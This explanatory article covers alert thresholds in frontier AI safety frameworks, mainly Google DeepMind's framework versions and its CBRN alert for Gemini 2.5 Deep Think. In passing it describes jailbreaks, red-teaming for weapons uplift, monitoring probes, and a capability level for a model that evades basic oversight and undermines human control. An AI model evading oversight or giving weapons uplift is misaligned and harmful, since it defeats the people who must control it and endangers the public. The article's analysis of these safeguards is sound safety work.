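# Alert thresholds set below dangerous AI capability levels, and the time they leave to build safeguards

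## Why safeguards have to be started before a model becomes dangerous

An alert threshold is a level of AI capability that a developer sets somewhat below the level it regards as dangerous. When a model reaches the threshold, the developer starts preparing the protections that a dangerous model would need. It starts early because a model can gain a dangerous ability in a single training run, while protections against misuse of that ability can take months to build. Google DeepMind uses alert thresholds in its Frontier Safety Framework, the company's rulebook for severe risks. In August 2025, its model Gemini 2.5 Deep Think reached the alert threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons.

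### Capability thresholds and safeguards

A capability threshold describes in advance an ability that would make a model unsafe to release, or even to store, without protection. Thresholds can also be based on the computing power used in training, a numerical level of risk, or a specific attack scenario, according to *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. Computing power is easy to measure but a poor guide to danger. A numerical risk level addresses the danger directly, but nobody can yet estimate it reliably. Most companies have settled on capability as a compromise.

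According to the Forum's brief, Anthropic's threshold for CBRN weapons in May 2025 was a model that could significantly help people with a basic scientific or technical background obtain, produce or deploy them. Anthropic judged this by comparing what potential attackers could achieve with full access to the model and what they could achieve with the online resources of 2023, assuming they had funding and up to a year. The ability that a model adds is called uplift.

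Companies use different baselines for that comparison. OpenAI used the tools available in 2021, while Amazon used the research and tools publicly available at the time of the comparison. If the baseline moves, each new model may look like a small step beyond the last, even as absolute capability approaches a dangerous level. A fixed baseline avoids this but becomes outdated. Every company also qualifies the uplift as "significant", "meaningful" or "material", and the industry has no agreed measure for any of these words. Thresholds therefore depend partly on judgment, which makes it harder to set an alert at a known distance below them.

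The first version of Google DeepMind's framework set a cyber threshold at a model that could enable an amateur to carry out sophisticated and severe attacks, such as disrupting critical national infrastructure. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024), from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reproduces that threshold. The current edition of the framework, Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), words it more generally. The company calls each of its thresholds a critical capability level (CCL), a level at which a model without safeguards may pose a heightened risk of severe harm.

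Safeguards against misuse fall into two groups. Deployment safeguards stop users of a released model from getting dangerous help from it. They include training the model to refuse, monitoring conversations, verifying users, and finding and blocking jailbreaks, which are patterns of dialogue that get a model to break its rules. Security safeguards protect the model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that a thief would need to run a copy. Both are necessary because anyone who has the weights can undo refusal training with a modest amount of further training.

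Deployment safeguards and security are needed at different times. For a model able to help with bioweapons, METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) recommends against deployment, even inside the company, if the developer cannot prevent users from getting that help. If the developer cannot protect the weights, it should secure them as far as possible and build no more models of that kind until its security improves. Deployment safeguards therefore have to be ready by release, but security has to be ready as soon as the weights exist, even if the developer delays release.

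### The timing problem

In a hypothetical case, a developer finishes training a model in month 0, and tests show that it has crossed the dangerous capability level. The safeguards it needs will take eight months to build and test.

If the developer waits until the safeguards are ready in month 8 to release the model, it loses eight months of revenue, perhaps to a less careful competitor. Meanwhile, the weights are stored on servers whose security was adequate only for the previous model. If it releases the model in month 0, the dangerous ability is open to misuse for eight months. To avoid both problems, the developer would have had to start building the safeguards in month −8, when its best model was weaker and didn't need them.

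That option requires the developer to have had a reason to start in month −8. A forecast is a weak reason, because forecasts of AI capabilities are unreliable and easy to dismiss when the work is expensive. With an alert threshold, the developer starts when it observes that a model has reached a capability level that is, as best anyone can judge, at least eight months short of dangerous.

Lead time is the time between the alert and the moment a model reaches the dangerous level. If safeguards take eight months to build and work starts at the alert, a ten-month lead time means they are finished two months early. With a five-month lead time they are three months late, and during those months the developer has to choose between waiting and going without finished safeguards. In general, the shortfall is the build time minus the lead time, whenever that figure is positive.

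Some protections don't need such a head start. In *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, Karnofsky (2024) pointed out that if quick, cheap measures can remove a risk, a developer can apply them as soon as the risk seems at all plausible. But he gave three examples of protections that could take a long time to prepare: refusals that hold up against determined jailbreaking, security that protects model weights from thieves with inside help, and assurance that a model will not seek power against its developers' wishes. Reliable refusal was still an open research problem when he wrote, with no guarantee of a solution by any given date. A real developer therefore can't count on a timeline as predictable as the eight months in the invented case.

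Developers face the same problem when they argue that a model is safe to release. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper, distinguishes two forms. In an inability case, the developer argues that the model lacks the skill to cause severe harm. In a control case, the developer accepts that the model has the skill and argues that safeguards keep bad actors from using it. The inability case no longer holds once the model crosses the threshold. A control case can replace it immediately only if the safeguards already exist and testers have already tried to break them.

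### Measuring the distance

The safety buffer is the distance in capability between the alert and the dangerous level. According to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, one practical reason for a buffer is that developers cannot test a model continuously, so without one a model could pass the dangerous level between two rounds of tests. The paper says developers set the buffer in months or in effective compute, then choose a test result that indicates a model is that far from the dangerous level. Choosing that result involves a good deal of guesswork, because test scores don't directly measure how many months away the dangerous level is.

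Effective compute is the computing power used in training, adjusted for better algorithms so that models from different years can be compared. If a new method reaches the same performance with half the computation, the compute used with it counts double. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) cites as an example Anthropic's 2024 policy, which required a comprehensive new assessment when a model's effective compute had grown fourfold or it had gained six months' worth of fine-tuning (further training of a finished model). A buffer measured in effective compute does not guarantee any particular lead time, because models cross it in fewer months when progress speeds up.

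Alert thresholds assume that a test captures what the model can really do. Elicitation means drawing out a model's full ability, for instance by giving it tools, better prompts or more time to reason. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* cites work by Glazunov and Brand, who used such techniques to improve performance on a cybersecurity benchmark by up to twenty times. A developer that elicits weakly will underestimate how close its models are to danger, and its alert will come late.

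### From early warning to the Seoul commitments

The idea of using tests as a warning predates the company frameworks. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar et al., 2023), with contributors from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and several universities and research centres, proposed that developers check weaker models for danger signs before training a stronger one. The weaker models could come from earlier training runs or be small experimental models built on the way to the new one. Developers would use the results to forecast the planned model's capabilities, then keep testing at intervals during training. If the results were worrying enough, they would delay the run, pause it or train a smaller model.

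The paper recommends that tests cover a wide range of difficulty, so that researchers can follow a capability as it approaches a possible danger threshold instead of discovering afterward that a model has passed it. It also recommends that developers avoid firm promises to customers and investors about release dates, which makes it easier to delay a release when necessary.

Shevlane and colleagues also described two ways the method could fail. Some abilities appear only at larger scale, so a weaker model shows no sign of them and there may be no alert before a model is dangerous. Others go unnoticed in existing models, so the alert comes after people already have the model. GPT-3, for example, had been available for many months before researchers found that prompting it to reason step by step could greatly improve its performance.

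In September 2023 METR, then called ARC Evals, proposed the approach as a company policy, called a responsible scaling policy. Under such a policy, a developer states which capabilities its current protections can handle, tests for early warning signs, and pauses if the protections fall behind. METR worried that tests sensitive enough to catch every early sign might constantly raise false alarms, and it was unsure whether anyone could build tests that avoided both missed signs and constant false alarms.

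On 17 May 2024, Google DeepMind published *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework* (Dragan, King and Dafoe, 2024), which promised "early warning evaluations" to test how close a model is to a critical level. The company said it would run them often enough to have notice before a model reached that level.

Four days later, on the opening day of the AI Seoul Summit, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) lists Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, Zhipu.ai of China and the Technology Innovation Institute of the United Arab Emirates among them. Each company promised to publish a safety framework setting out thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if no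 safeguards could keep its risks below the thresholds.

The signatories also undertook to monitor "how close a model or system is to such a breach". This is the closest the commitments come to an alert, but they don't specify how close a model must be before a company has to act, or what work the company must then begin. A commentary published with the full text, *New voluntary commitments AI Seoul Summit*, compared the three companies that already had frameworks and found that they handled timing differently. Anthropic had committed to having specified safeguards in place before a model reached its threshold, or else pausing. OpenAI had committed to reducing the risk to an acceptable level, with a pause as a last resort. Google had committed to making a plan once it detected warning signs.

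### Tripwires and alerts

Holden Karnofsky, who had worked with METR on the first scaling policies, set out the general scheme in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). In an if-then commitment, a developer promises that if a model has capability X, it will delay deployment or development until safeguards Y are in place. Karnofsky called capability X a tripwire. In his example, the tripwire is the ability to advise a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance, perhaps above 10 percent, of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging CBRN weapon. He imagined someone with a college education, about $50,000 and six months, but no deep expertise. A developer that could not protect such a model should neither deploy nor store it.

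An ordinary tripwire warns of something that has yet to arrive, but Karnofsky's tripwire marks the level at which a model is already dangerous. His later paper limits tripwires to capabilities that "could pose serious catastrophic risks", so the safeguards must already be working by the time a model crosses one. An alert threshold sits lower, and crossing it obliges the developer to assess the model more closely and prepare. A false alert mostly wastes some preparation, and a missed one reduces the time left to build safeguards. At the tripwire, a false reading can halt a harmless product, and a missed crossing puts a dangerous model into use without protection.

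Karnofsky knew that a commitment triggered only at the tripwire might come too late, so he suggested a "buffer" that would make the safeguards mandatory when tests suggested that the tripwire was fairly near. This brings the whole obligation forward, including any pause. An alert like Google DeepMind's brings forward only the planning and early work, and finished safeguards are still not required until the critical level. The buffer is safer if the tests are poor, but an alert burdens the developer less if it turns out to be premature, so the developer can set it further from the danger.

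The tests available at the time were also better suited to an alert threshold below the dangerous level. In his December 2024 paper, Karnofsky noted that most evaluations set tasks far easier than those a catastrophe would require. Failing an easy test is good evidence that a model is well short of dangerous, but passing one shows very little. He therefore proposed "limit evals", the hardest tests that anyone could practically run within about a year, such as having a model guide an amateur through a harmless task as difficult as making a chemical or biological weapon. If a model has passed the easy tests but not the limit evals, its developer can no longer offer firm reassurance that it is safe, but has no proof that it is dangerous. An alert threshold gives the developer a definite step to take at that stage.

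A company's framework can include lower thresholds that are not alerts. In April 2026 Google DeepMind added tracked capability levels (TCLs), which also sit below its critical levels but mark risks of significant but not severe harm and have a lighter process. A model at a TCL already poses a risk that needs managing, whereas a model at an alert threshold may not yet pose an unacceptable risk.

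## How Google DeepMind's alert rule works

Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. Its *Frontier safety* page lists three revisions: version 2.0 (February 2025), version 3.0 (September 2025) and version 3.1 (17 April 2026). In every version, a model's test results can trigger preparations before any model reaches a critical capability level (CCL). Version 1.0 also gave figures for how often to test and described a pause in deployment or development if safeguards were late, but version 3.1 includes neither the figures nor the pause.

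### From assessment to release

Under version 3.1, Google DeepMind assesses a new frontier model for severe risks before first releasing it outside the company. It can skip this "critical capability assessment" for a low-risk release, such as one to a few trusted testers, if its internal reviewers accept the remaining risk. Later versions of the same model get a quicker check first, typically after a round of post-training, the stage that turns a raw model into a usable one. Staff look at the new version's size, origins and scores on general benchmarks, and sometimes run a lighter set of danger tests. They repeat the full assessment only if the new version is materially more capable and the gain could undermine the company's earlier reasons for accepting the risk.

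The only fixed event that assessments are tied to is a model's first external release. The company also assesses unfinished models "as appropriate", but it does not commit to a full assessment when training ends, which is when the finished weights could first be stolen. A model could therefore be on company servers for some time before anyone establishes that it has reached a CCL. For security to be ready by the end of training, an earlier model has to trigger the alert.

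The assessment relies mainly on early warning evaluations, which test for the specific ways the company thinks a model could contribute to harm. Testers try to give the model the software tools and computing time it would have in real use, because its score without them might understate its abilities. For AI research, the company can also look at how much its models are speeding up its own work. It reasons that outsiders are unlikely to try harder than Google to get help with AI research, though they may try harder than its testers to get help with an attack.

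The company sets alert thresholds for CCLs "designed to flag when a CCL may be reached before" the next critical capability assessment. These thresholds can draw on expert judgment and other information, not only test scores. When a model crosses one, staff assess how close the model is to the CCL and what risk it poses, with outside experts "as needed". That assessment shapes a response plan to prepare for future models that reach the CCL. The company sets no deadline for the plan or the resulting work.

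Most response plans centre on applying safeguards. For the CBRN, cyber and manipulation CCLs, the company recommends Security Level 2+, which adds measures against insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers to the second of the security levels for model weights defined by RAND, a US research organisation. For deployment, the company describes a process instead of a fixed standard. Staff build safeguards, try to break them, improve them, and estimate the remaining risk. If the model has reached a CCL, they must also write a safety case, the structured argument that the risk is now acceptable.

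A body that the company calls only "the appropriate governance function" makes the final decision on release. It can weigh how well the safeguards work, how widely the model will be available and how often people have attempted that kind of misuse. It can also consider whether a competitor already offers a similar model with weaker protection, in which case Google's release adds less risk. Considering competitors is reasonable for a single decision, but it lets Google lower its standard as they lower theirs.

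For misuse risks, Google DeepMind needs acceptable deployment safeguards only to release a model externally, not to keep developing it or using it internally. Its security condition also applies to further development, but it can accept less than the recommended level of security if, for example, other developers don't protect similar models any better.

### The three levels on one scale

The CCL is the highest of the three levels. For CBRN weapons, Google DeepMind defines it as a model that gives "low to medium resourced actors uplift in reference scenarios", resulting in severe additional expected harm. Uplift is measured against what those actors could do without generative AI. The tracked capability level (TCL) for CBRN covers the same actors and the same kind of help, but involves a material risk of attacks causing significant rather than severe harm.

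| Level | What it marks | What the company must do |
|---|---|---|
| Alert threshold | A model may reach the CCL before the next full assessment | Judge how close the model is, analyse the risk and write a response plan |
| TCL | Without safeguards, the model may pose a heightened risk of significant harm | Reduce the remaining risk to an acceptable level and have it reviewed before release |
| CCL | Without safeguards, the model may pose a heightened risk of severe harm | Do the same for severe harm, support it with a safety case, and meet the recommended security level or justify another |

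Both the alert threshold and the TCL lie below the CCL, but the company has not published which of the two is lower. Their order could also change. A TCL marks a fixed amount of harm, but the alert threshold depends on how fast models are improving, so it should move down when progress speeds up.

If a model has crossed an alert threshold but reached no TCL or CCL, Google DeepMind treats its risk as acceptable for deployment and further development. If the model has reached the CBRN TCL, the company must have adequate safeguards before releasing it. Those safeguards address the same kind of misuse as the CCL, so they may give the company a more solid head start than a response plan would. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review by a member of the research group GovAI, welcomes TCLs for this reason and recommends that other companies consider something similar. It also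 criticizes Google DeepMind for not explaining where significant harm ends and severe harm begins, since the two CBRN levels differ only in the severity of harm.

Google DeepMind has no alert thresholds for TCLs themselves. Its early warning evaluations measure how close a model is to a TCL, but the company has no rule requiring staff to start work at a set distance below it.

The only other TCL concerns stealth and situational awareness. A model reaches this level when it understands its own circumstances and can evade basic oversight well enough that, without further safeguards, the company "cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control". The company then periodically reviews the risk, including from its internal use of the model. The GovAI review calls this definition vague and asks which tests would show that a model had met it.

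### What changed between versions

| | 1.0 (May 2024) | 2.0 (February 2025) | 3.0 (September 2025) | 3.1 (April 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| When to test | Every sixfold rise in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress, as an aim | "Regularly", and when a model could show an exceptional gain | Before first external release, and after a material gain in capability | As in 3.0, but a gain counts only if it could undermine the earlier risk judgment |
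| What raises the alert | Passing a set of early warning evaluations | Reaching an alert threshold on the evaluations | As in 2.0, or the company's own research progress for AI research | Evaluation results, expert judgment or other information |
| If safeguards are late | Pause deployment or development, or take other steps | The response plan may include a pause | No pause clause, but conditions for accepting the risk | As in 3.0, with firmer wording |
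| If the model is still far from the CCL | No provision | The plan may add further assessments | As in 2.0 | The plan may move the alert threshold |

Google DeepMind estimated in version 1.0 that a sixfold rise in effective compute corresponds roughly to a model 2 to 2.5 times as large. This testing interval was wider than the fourfold rise in Anthropic's 2024 policy, and Google DeepMind said it was "aiming" for it. Still, an outsider with an estimate of a model's training compute could have asked whether a test was overdue. That is much harder when the schedule depends on the company's own view of whether a new version is materially more capable.

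Under the original framework, if a model reached the alert threshold before its safeguards were ready, Google DeepMind would put deployment or development on hold or "implement additional protocols", such as more precise tests. Both options were meant to ensure that no model reached a critical capability level (CCL) without adequate security, and that the company did not deploy a model at that level without adequate deployment safeguards. In version 2.0, Google DeepMind wrote that a response plan "may involve" a pause when readily available safeguards might not be enough. In version 3.0, it removed that passage and listed conditions under which it would accept a model's risk.

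Those conditions preserve part of the original pause. The company still has to approve the remaining risk before it releases a model that has reached a CCL, so late safeguards should delay the release. But the original pause could begin at the alert, before the model reached the CCL, and it could stop development as well as deployment. Since version 3.0, the framework has not linked an alert to a pause. If a model reaches a CCL and its security is inadequate, the conditions imply that further development is unacceptable, but the company does not say what it would do.

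Other edits made the framework stricter. Version 2.0 required an approved safety case only before general public release. Version 3.0 extended this to external releases generally and, for models able to speed up AI research, to large-scale use inside Google. Version 3.0 also introduced the conditions for accepting a model at a CCL with "if, for example". Version 3.1 dropped "for example", which makes the list look less optional.

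The CCLs have also changed, and each alert threshold changes with its CCL. In version 2.0, a model reached the CBRN level if it could significantly assist a poorly resourced attacker, substantially increasing their ability to cause mass casualties. The current definition, introduced in version 3.0, also covers attackers with medium resources and is based on expected harm. Flynn, King and Dragan (2025), in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*, explained that the company had sharpened its definitions to identify the threats that warrant the strictest governance. In the process, it removed most of the remaining numbers. Version 1.0 illustrated its lower CCL for AI research with a threefold increase in the pace of algorithmic progress, and version 2.0 gave the example of doubling the 2020–2024 rate of AI progress. Since version 3.0, the definition has required only that progress accelerate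 "substantially" from historical rates.

### Test intervals and build times

No version bases the distance between the alert and the CCL on the time needed to build safeguards. In version 1.0, Google DeepMind set both the safety buffer and the interval between tests at a sixfold rise in effective compute or three months of fine-tuning. It planned to design tests that a model would pass before it came that close to the CCL. If a model failed the tests, the next round would then take place before a successor could reach the CCL.

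This guarantees a warning, but not enough time to act on it. Suppose the CCL lies at 600 units of effective compute and models pass the tests from 100 units upward. The company tests a model at 99 units, and it fails. On the sixfold schedule, the next test comes at 594 units. The new model passes, so the company gets its alert when reaching the CCL would take only 1 percent more effective compute. If the first test had come at 101 units, the company would have had almost the entire sixfold increase in which to build safeguards. The lead time depends on where the tests happen to fall, and it can be almost zero however long the safeguards take to build.

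In version 1.0 the pause made up for this, because the company could stop until its safeguards were ready if an alert came too late. Later versions still match the buffer to the gap between assessments, but they don't firmly commit the company to pausing when that gap is too short to build safeguards. Since version 3.0, assessments have followed releases and gains in capability, so the gap between them is irregular and the size of the buffer needed is uncertain.

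In version 1.0, the company said it intended to forecast when models would reach the CCLs, to "inform our preparations", but the later versions do not repeat this. Google DeepMind researchers wrote in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* that developers can prepare safeguards "on appropriate timescales" based on forecasts of when a model will reach a threshold. A developer could compare such a forecast directly with the time it needs to build safeguards, but the company has not made that comparison part of its alert rule.

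However, the company also says in version 3.1 that it cannot always anticipate which safeguards will suit models beyond the current frontier, so it may determine the specific measures only "when a T/CCL is reached", in light of the threats at that time. If it waited until then, much of the design work would begin when the finished safeguards were due. The policy would not require it to wait, since the company says that it applies safeguards before a TCL or CCL "where appropriate".

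Google DeepMind has given two different descriptions of the buffer between its alert thresholds and the CCLs. *Gemini 2.5* (2025), the technical report on that family of models, describes the thresholds as "set significantly below the actual CCLs", while the glossary in version 3.1 of the Frontier Safety Framework places them "marginally earlier". In both descriptions, the buffer is meant to catch a model that might reach a CCL before the next assessment. The company has not published the thresholds, so outsiders cannot tell whether it moved its alerts closer to the CCLs or only changed the wording.

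The framework may have given Google more lead time than its wording requires. In *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, Shah and Farquhar (2026) credited it with getting Google to start on safeguards "well in advance of when they would be needed". Their example was probes, small detectors that read a model's internal activity for signs of misuse. Adding probes to a live product is complicated because it affects many parts of Google's computing systems. Shah and Farquhar both work on the company's safety team, so this is an insider's assessment, and they gave no dates to check it against.

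### Moving the alert and testing more often

Version 3.1 adds a clause for alerts that come early. If staff judge that a model is far from the CCL and that its risks are still acceptable, they can use the response plan to reset the alert threshold so that the safety buffer stays the right size. Without such a clause, every later model would also cross a threshold that was set too low, and the company would learn nothing new from the alert. A higher threshold can give a new warning when a model is close to the CCL.

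The danger is that the company can use the same clause to postpone work on safeguards. The people who would have to start that work may also decide that the alert was premature, and the framework does not require the company to publish the old threshold, the new one or its reasons. Each increase in the threshold might look sensible by itself, but together they could use up the buffer. In versions 2.0 and 3.0, the prescribed option for a model still far from the CCL was to watch it more closely by adding assessment processes, whereas the newer option changes what counts as a warning.

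Since version 2.0, the company has said that it may run early warning evaluations more often, or adjust its alert thresholds, if the rate of progress suggests that the safety buffer is no longer adequate. Suppose that models currently take six months to cross the buffer, and that progress then doubles in speed, so they take three. With monthly tests, the company would learn within a month that a model had crossed the alert threshold, and would still have at least two months left. Testing even more often could not give it more than three months. If the safeguards take eight months, as in the earlier example, the company has to lower the alert threshold.

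Google DeepMind does not say how much faster progress must become before it acts, or how it measures the rate of progress. One possible measure is a single score for overall AI capability, which Shah and Farquhar say their team worked on with the research organisation Epoch, mainly to detect when progress accelerates. The team has also used the score to decide which models most need assessment.

Both remedies assume that gradual increases in computing power and research effort do not produce large, sudden jumps in general capability. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* calls this approximate continuity. The authors accept that progress could still become much faster in calendar time. A buffer in effective compute, as in version 1.0, would still catch a model then if the company kept to its test schedule, but the company would have fewer months to respond.

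### Objections to the wording

Critics objected to the first version within days. Stein-Perlman (2024), in *DeepMind’s “Frontier Safety Framework” is weak and unambitious*, noted that the company repeatedly used the word "aim" but never used "commit". He found the testing plans reasonable, but said they didn't link particular test results to particular safeguards. He thought the text was too imprecise for the company to commit to even if it wanted to. He also criticised the lack of outside accountability and the lack of any plan to announce when a model had crossed a threshold. The company did later announce the CBRN alert for Gemini 2.5 Deep Think.

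A DeepMind staff member replied that the company preferred to try the framework out and fix its problems first, since the science was at an early stage. The staff member was also glad that Google's leadership thought carefully about which commitments it was willing to make. The safety team accepted that the framework contained no commitments and gave the same explanation in *AGI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind*, an August 2024 summary of its work. The team argued that what mattered was whether the company did the work, and that the company had already run and published dangerous capability tests on Gemini 1.5.

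One reader of that summary objected that a promise to "formulate a response plan" commits the company only to doing something unspecified, and argued that the field being so new is a reason for more caution in building powerful AI. The reader also asked what the company would need to learn before it could make firm commitments. Another reader asked whether the buffer left enough time for security work that takes a long time to set up, such as vetting and protecting the supply chain.

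The argument that the science is at an early stage is strongest for the safeguards, because a rule written in 2024 might have locked the company into defences that attackers could soon defeat. It is weaker for the test schedule and the pause, because the company could have kept both and still changed the tests and safeguards. After two years and three revisions, the company describes its procedures in much more detail but gives fewer figures that anyone could use to check them. Shah and Farquhar nevertheless consider version 2.0 substantially stronger, because it made clearer which safeguards the company expected at each level of danger.

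Google DeepMind also justifies flexibility by saying that risk assessment still involves subjective judgment and that safeguards should be proportionate, "balancing safety with innovation". It argues that some safeguards do society much less good if only one company adopts them, and in version 2.0 it said that its own adoption of the protocols might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. It deleted that statement in version 3.0 but kept the argument.

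Loose wording is common across the industry. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8 to 34 percent, with a median of 18. Most companies used phrases such as "may consider" for major steps like pausing development, and they tended to promise safeguards without specifying them in advance. The researchers scored written commitments, so a company would get no credit for doing more than it promised. A framework that combined the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54 percent, which suggests that the state of the science is not the only reason for the low scores.

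Some companies put more in writing about testing and pausing. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) cites METR's count of twelve policies, of which nine set requirements for how often to test, nine gave conditions for halting deployment and eight for halting development. The paper warns that when outsiders cannot compare or audit thresholds, a company can justify almost any pace of release while claiming to be as careful as its competitors.

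The wording now has legal consequences too. As Stelling and colleagues note, California's SB-53 allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of a company's own framework, although it is unclear what counts as a violation. A regulator could much more easily prove that a company had missed a test due after a sixfold rise in effective compute than that it had broken a rule saying it "may" test more often.

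## The CBRN alert on Gemini 2.5 Deep Think

On 1 August 2025, Google released Gemini 2.5 Deep Think to subscribers of its Google AI Ultra plan. The model explores several lines of reasoning at once and spends longer on a problem than Gemini 2.5 Pro, the main model in the same family. Subscribers got a fixed number of prompts a day, according to the launch announcement, *Try Deep Think in the Gemini app*. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025), which covers the model's abilities and safety tests, reported the company's first CBRN alert the same day.

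In version 2.0 of the framework, then in force, Google DeepMind (2025) singled out models for testing if they might show an exceptional gain in capability. Deep Think qualified, and the company ran its full set of evaluations because the model had "exceptional differences" from the Gemini 2.5 Pro models it had already tested. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many fields, Deep Think scored 34.8 percent and Gemini 2.5 Pro 21.6 percent. On the problems of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, Deep Think scored 60.7 percent, enough for a bronze medal, while Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 31.6 percent, too low for a medal.

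The model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro had come out five weeks earlier, on 27 June. A company that tested only at fixed intervals of several months could have released Deep Think based on the Gemini 2.5 Pro results.

A model reached the relevant CCL, CBRN Uplift Level 1, if it could "significantly assist a low-resourced actor with dual-use scientific protocols", and if that help produced "a substantial increase in ability to cause a mass casualty event". Dual-use protocols are scientific procedures with both legitimate and harmful applications. As in version 3.1, the baseline was the same actor without generative AI. The second condition is harder to test because an attacker has to complete every essential step, so a model can help a great deal with one step and leave the overall chance of success almost unchanged.

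### The evidence behind the alert

Google DeepMind published results on six sets of multiple-choice questions. One set covered troubleshooting in virology laboratories, three came from LAB-Bench, a benchmark of biology research skills, and two came from the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, which tests related knowledge in biology and chemistry. Testers averaged the scores over 100 runs with shuffled answer options, so that a model could not benefit from favoring a particular position, such as the first. Deep Think beat the best previous Gemini model on all six sets.

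The company considers the knowledge these questions test "necessary, but not sufficient" for helping someone cause severe harm. A low score is therefore reassuring, as with the easy tests Karnofsky described, but a high score is little evidence that the model could give such help.

By August 2025 the scores were little reason for reassurance. Google DeepMind had compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, added human experts' scores to the same chart. Gemini 2.5 Pro outperformed the experts on three of the six test sets and was plausibly within the margin of error on the other three. The virology comparison favors the model because the experts took a harder version of the test. Deep Think scored higher than Gemini 2.5 Pro on every set. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations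 of AI labs actually measure the risk* found that models across the field had come close to perfect scores on most public multiple-choice tests of this kind.

The format of the virology test can also hide progress. Google DeepMind used a version with one correct answer per question, whereas the test's makers recommend asking for all the correct answers. OpenAI's models o1 and o3 both scored 59 percent on the easier version, but as Reed and colleagues pointed out, o1 scored 35 percent and o3 44 percent on the harder one.

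Open-ended questions on biological, radiological and nuclear topics gave a more detailed picture. They ranged from questions a layperson might ask to ones that only someone with a doctorate and years of experience could answer. Specialists judged whether the responses were accurate, complete and usable. On the same prompts, Deep Think often gave more detail than earlier models and was sometimes more accurate. Some answers were "potentially actionable and practically realistic", but the model did not consistently get a user through all the key bottlenecks. Google DeepMind had described Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers in very similar terms without raising a CBRN alert, so these results alone do not explain why it raised one for Deep Think. The company asked no open-ended questions about chemical weapons and relied on outside testers to cover chemistry.

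For Deep Think, the company added an in-depth red-teaming exercise, in which experts play the attacker and try to get dangerous help from the model. Eight internal and seven external experts worked through specific scenarios, covering everything a low-resourced actor would need to carry out an attack. The company chose scenarios in areas where routine tests and the model's current performance had given early signs of concern. Afterwards, it asked the experts how much more likely a motivated attacker would be to succeed with the model, and how much time the model would save the attacker.

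The experts disagreed about how likely an attack was to succeed without the model, but they estimated that the model gave substantial uplift over web searches in some parts of the process. The size of the added risk depends on the chance of success without the model. If one expert puts that chance at 1 percent, another puts it at 10 percent, and both think the model doubles it, the first expects one extra success in a hundred attempts and the second expects ten. The company did not publish the experts' estimates of the baseline or the uplift.

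Independent groups also tested the model with their own methods, but had only interim results by the launch. They found that Deep Think distilled complex questions well, planned better than its predecessors and sometimes gave specific, usable technical help. However, its responses varied, and some contained errors that only an expert would notice, which is a real obstacle for an attacker who has nobody to check the answers.

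### Expert judgment as the trigger

Google DeepMind named the red-teaming and the model's general capabilities as the "primary drivers" of its conclusion that Deep Think had reached the alert threshold. It gave no test score that a model had to exceed. For its AI research alert, by contrast, it compared the model's average score on a set of research engineering tasks with a threshold. The model scored 0.96, on a scale where 1 matches a good human solution, which was below the threshold.

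Version 2.0 of the framework described an alert as a set of evaluations with "a specific 'alert threshold'". That wording suggests a threshold fixed in advance, but for CBRN the company relied on its experts' judgment after they studied the model. The broader wording of version 3.1 is closer to what the company had already done.

In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, researchers at Amazon and the consultancy Nemesys Insights, argued that red-teaming is good at discovering failures and showing that a dangerous capability exists. But they said it is not by itself a stable basis for deciding whether a model makes non-experts in general more capable than they would be without it. Researchers need a comparison group to decide that. The paper cited a RAND study that randomly assigned 15 teams to plan a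 biological attack with either the internet alone or the internet and a language model. The study found no statistically significant difference in the plans' viability, although it tested models from the summer of 2023. Gupta and colleagues added that even a controlled trial is hard to interpret if nobody has specified beforehand what result would count.

Evidence that a capability exists may be enough for an alert, because the company only has to show that models may be getting close to the point where a typical attacker would benefit. Choosing the most worrying scenarios also makes sense for an alert, even though it would exaggerate the average effect. With this approach, however, nobody outside the company can predict what will set off the alert or check whether the company judges its next model by the same standard. A different panel of 15 experts might also have reached a different conclusion.

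### At the alert threshold and possibly at the CCL

Google DeepMind concluded that Deep Think had reached the alert threshold and could not rule out that it had also reached the CCL. In the results table, the company wrote "CCL not reached" for other entries, but for CBRN it wrote that more evaluation was needed.

The model that set off the alert might already have been dangerous without safeguards, so the alert did not guarantee any time to build them. If safeguards take eight months to build, as in the earlier example, a developer that started when such an alert went off could have finished them eight months too late.

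Deep Think may simply have been a large step forward. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), part of a comparison of AI companies' safety practices, recorded Gemini 2.5 Pro as below the CBRN alert threshold. Going by the published dates, Google went from a model below the alert threshold to one possibly at the CCL in five weeks. The tests took place earlier, on dates Google has not published.

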